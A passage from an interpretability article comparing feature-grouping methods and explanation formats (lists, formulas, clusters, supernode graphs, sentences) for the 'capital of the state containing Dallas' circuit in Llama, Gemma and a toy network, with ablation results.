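All four grouping systems ran on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, now a standard test case. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier manual studies of Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B found very similar circuits, in which the model first retrieves the state and then its capital. The toy network is a simplified version of these circuits.

ADAG's ablations show how closely Llama resembles the toy network. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues ablated a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Ablating the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating an inhibitory group, "not[southern capitals]", raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Removing "Texas" from the toy network switches "say Austin" off completely, but "Austin"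 remained Llama's most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" group, so other neurons probably also carry information about the state.

The table shows five ways to write down an explanation of "say Austin" in the toy network, where the full answer is known.

| Form | Explanation of "say Austin" | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of sources | "Texas" 2, "capital" 2 | How much each source contributes | Whether one source would be enough |
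| Formula | max(0, 2A + 2B + 3D − 3) | The result of any combination of sources | Meaning, unless A, B and D have labels |
| Clusters of cases | Questions about Texas ("Texas", "capital"); recipes from the capital of France ("capital", recipe) | The different sets of sources that activate the target | Cases where the target stays off |
| Supernode graph | "Dallas" → "Texas" → "say Austin" ← "capital" | The order of the steps | How the arrows combine |
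| Sentence | "Active when the text asks for the capital of Texas" | A meaning that anyone can understand | The sources and the steps |

Attribution graphs and co-activation weights give ranked lists. None of the five systems produces a formula. The closest existing method is the one Friedman and colleagues used to find rules for attention features. In the toy network, a formula is the most informative form, because one can calculate the lists from it and predict new cases. In a real model, a formula may have hundreds of terms, and even one term, such as "Texas", could stand for dozens of features.

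Clusters work well for a target that different sources can activate separately. But they include only texts on which the target is active, so they miss inhibitors such as "Ohio", as co-activation weights do. Every text in a cluster may contain both "Texas" and "capital", but a reader can't tell whether the target needs both without seeing texts that contain only one.

A supernode graph also doesn't show whether "say Austin" needs both of its sources or either one, since two arrows point to it in both cases. The graph is still better than a sentence at predicting some failures. Someone who read only "the model recalls the state and names its capital" wouldn't expect Llama to answer "Texas" after losing the features for capitals. Probe prompting found a group called "Say (Texas)" in Gemma's graph, next to "Say (Austin)". If Llama has a similar group, the graph would explain that answer.

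Grouping features also makes it practical to test how the arrows combine. Testing every pair among the 458 features that probe prompting grouped would take 104,653 ablations per prompt. Eight groups form only 28 pairs, so 37 runs would be enough: one unchanged, eight with a single group ablated and 28 with two. Comparing the single and double ablations would show whether "say Austin" depends on both "Texas" and "capital" or just one of them. But the result would depend on the groups being complete. If half of the Texas features were missing from their group, ablating it might leave "say Austin" active, and the target would seem not to depend on "Texas".
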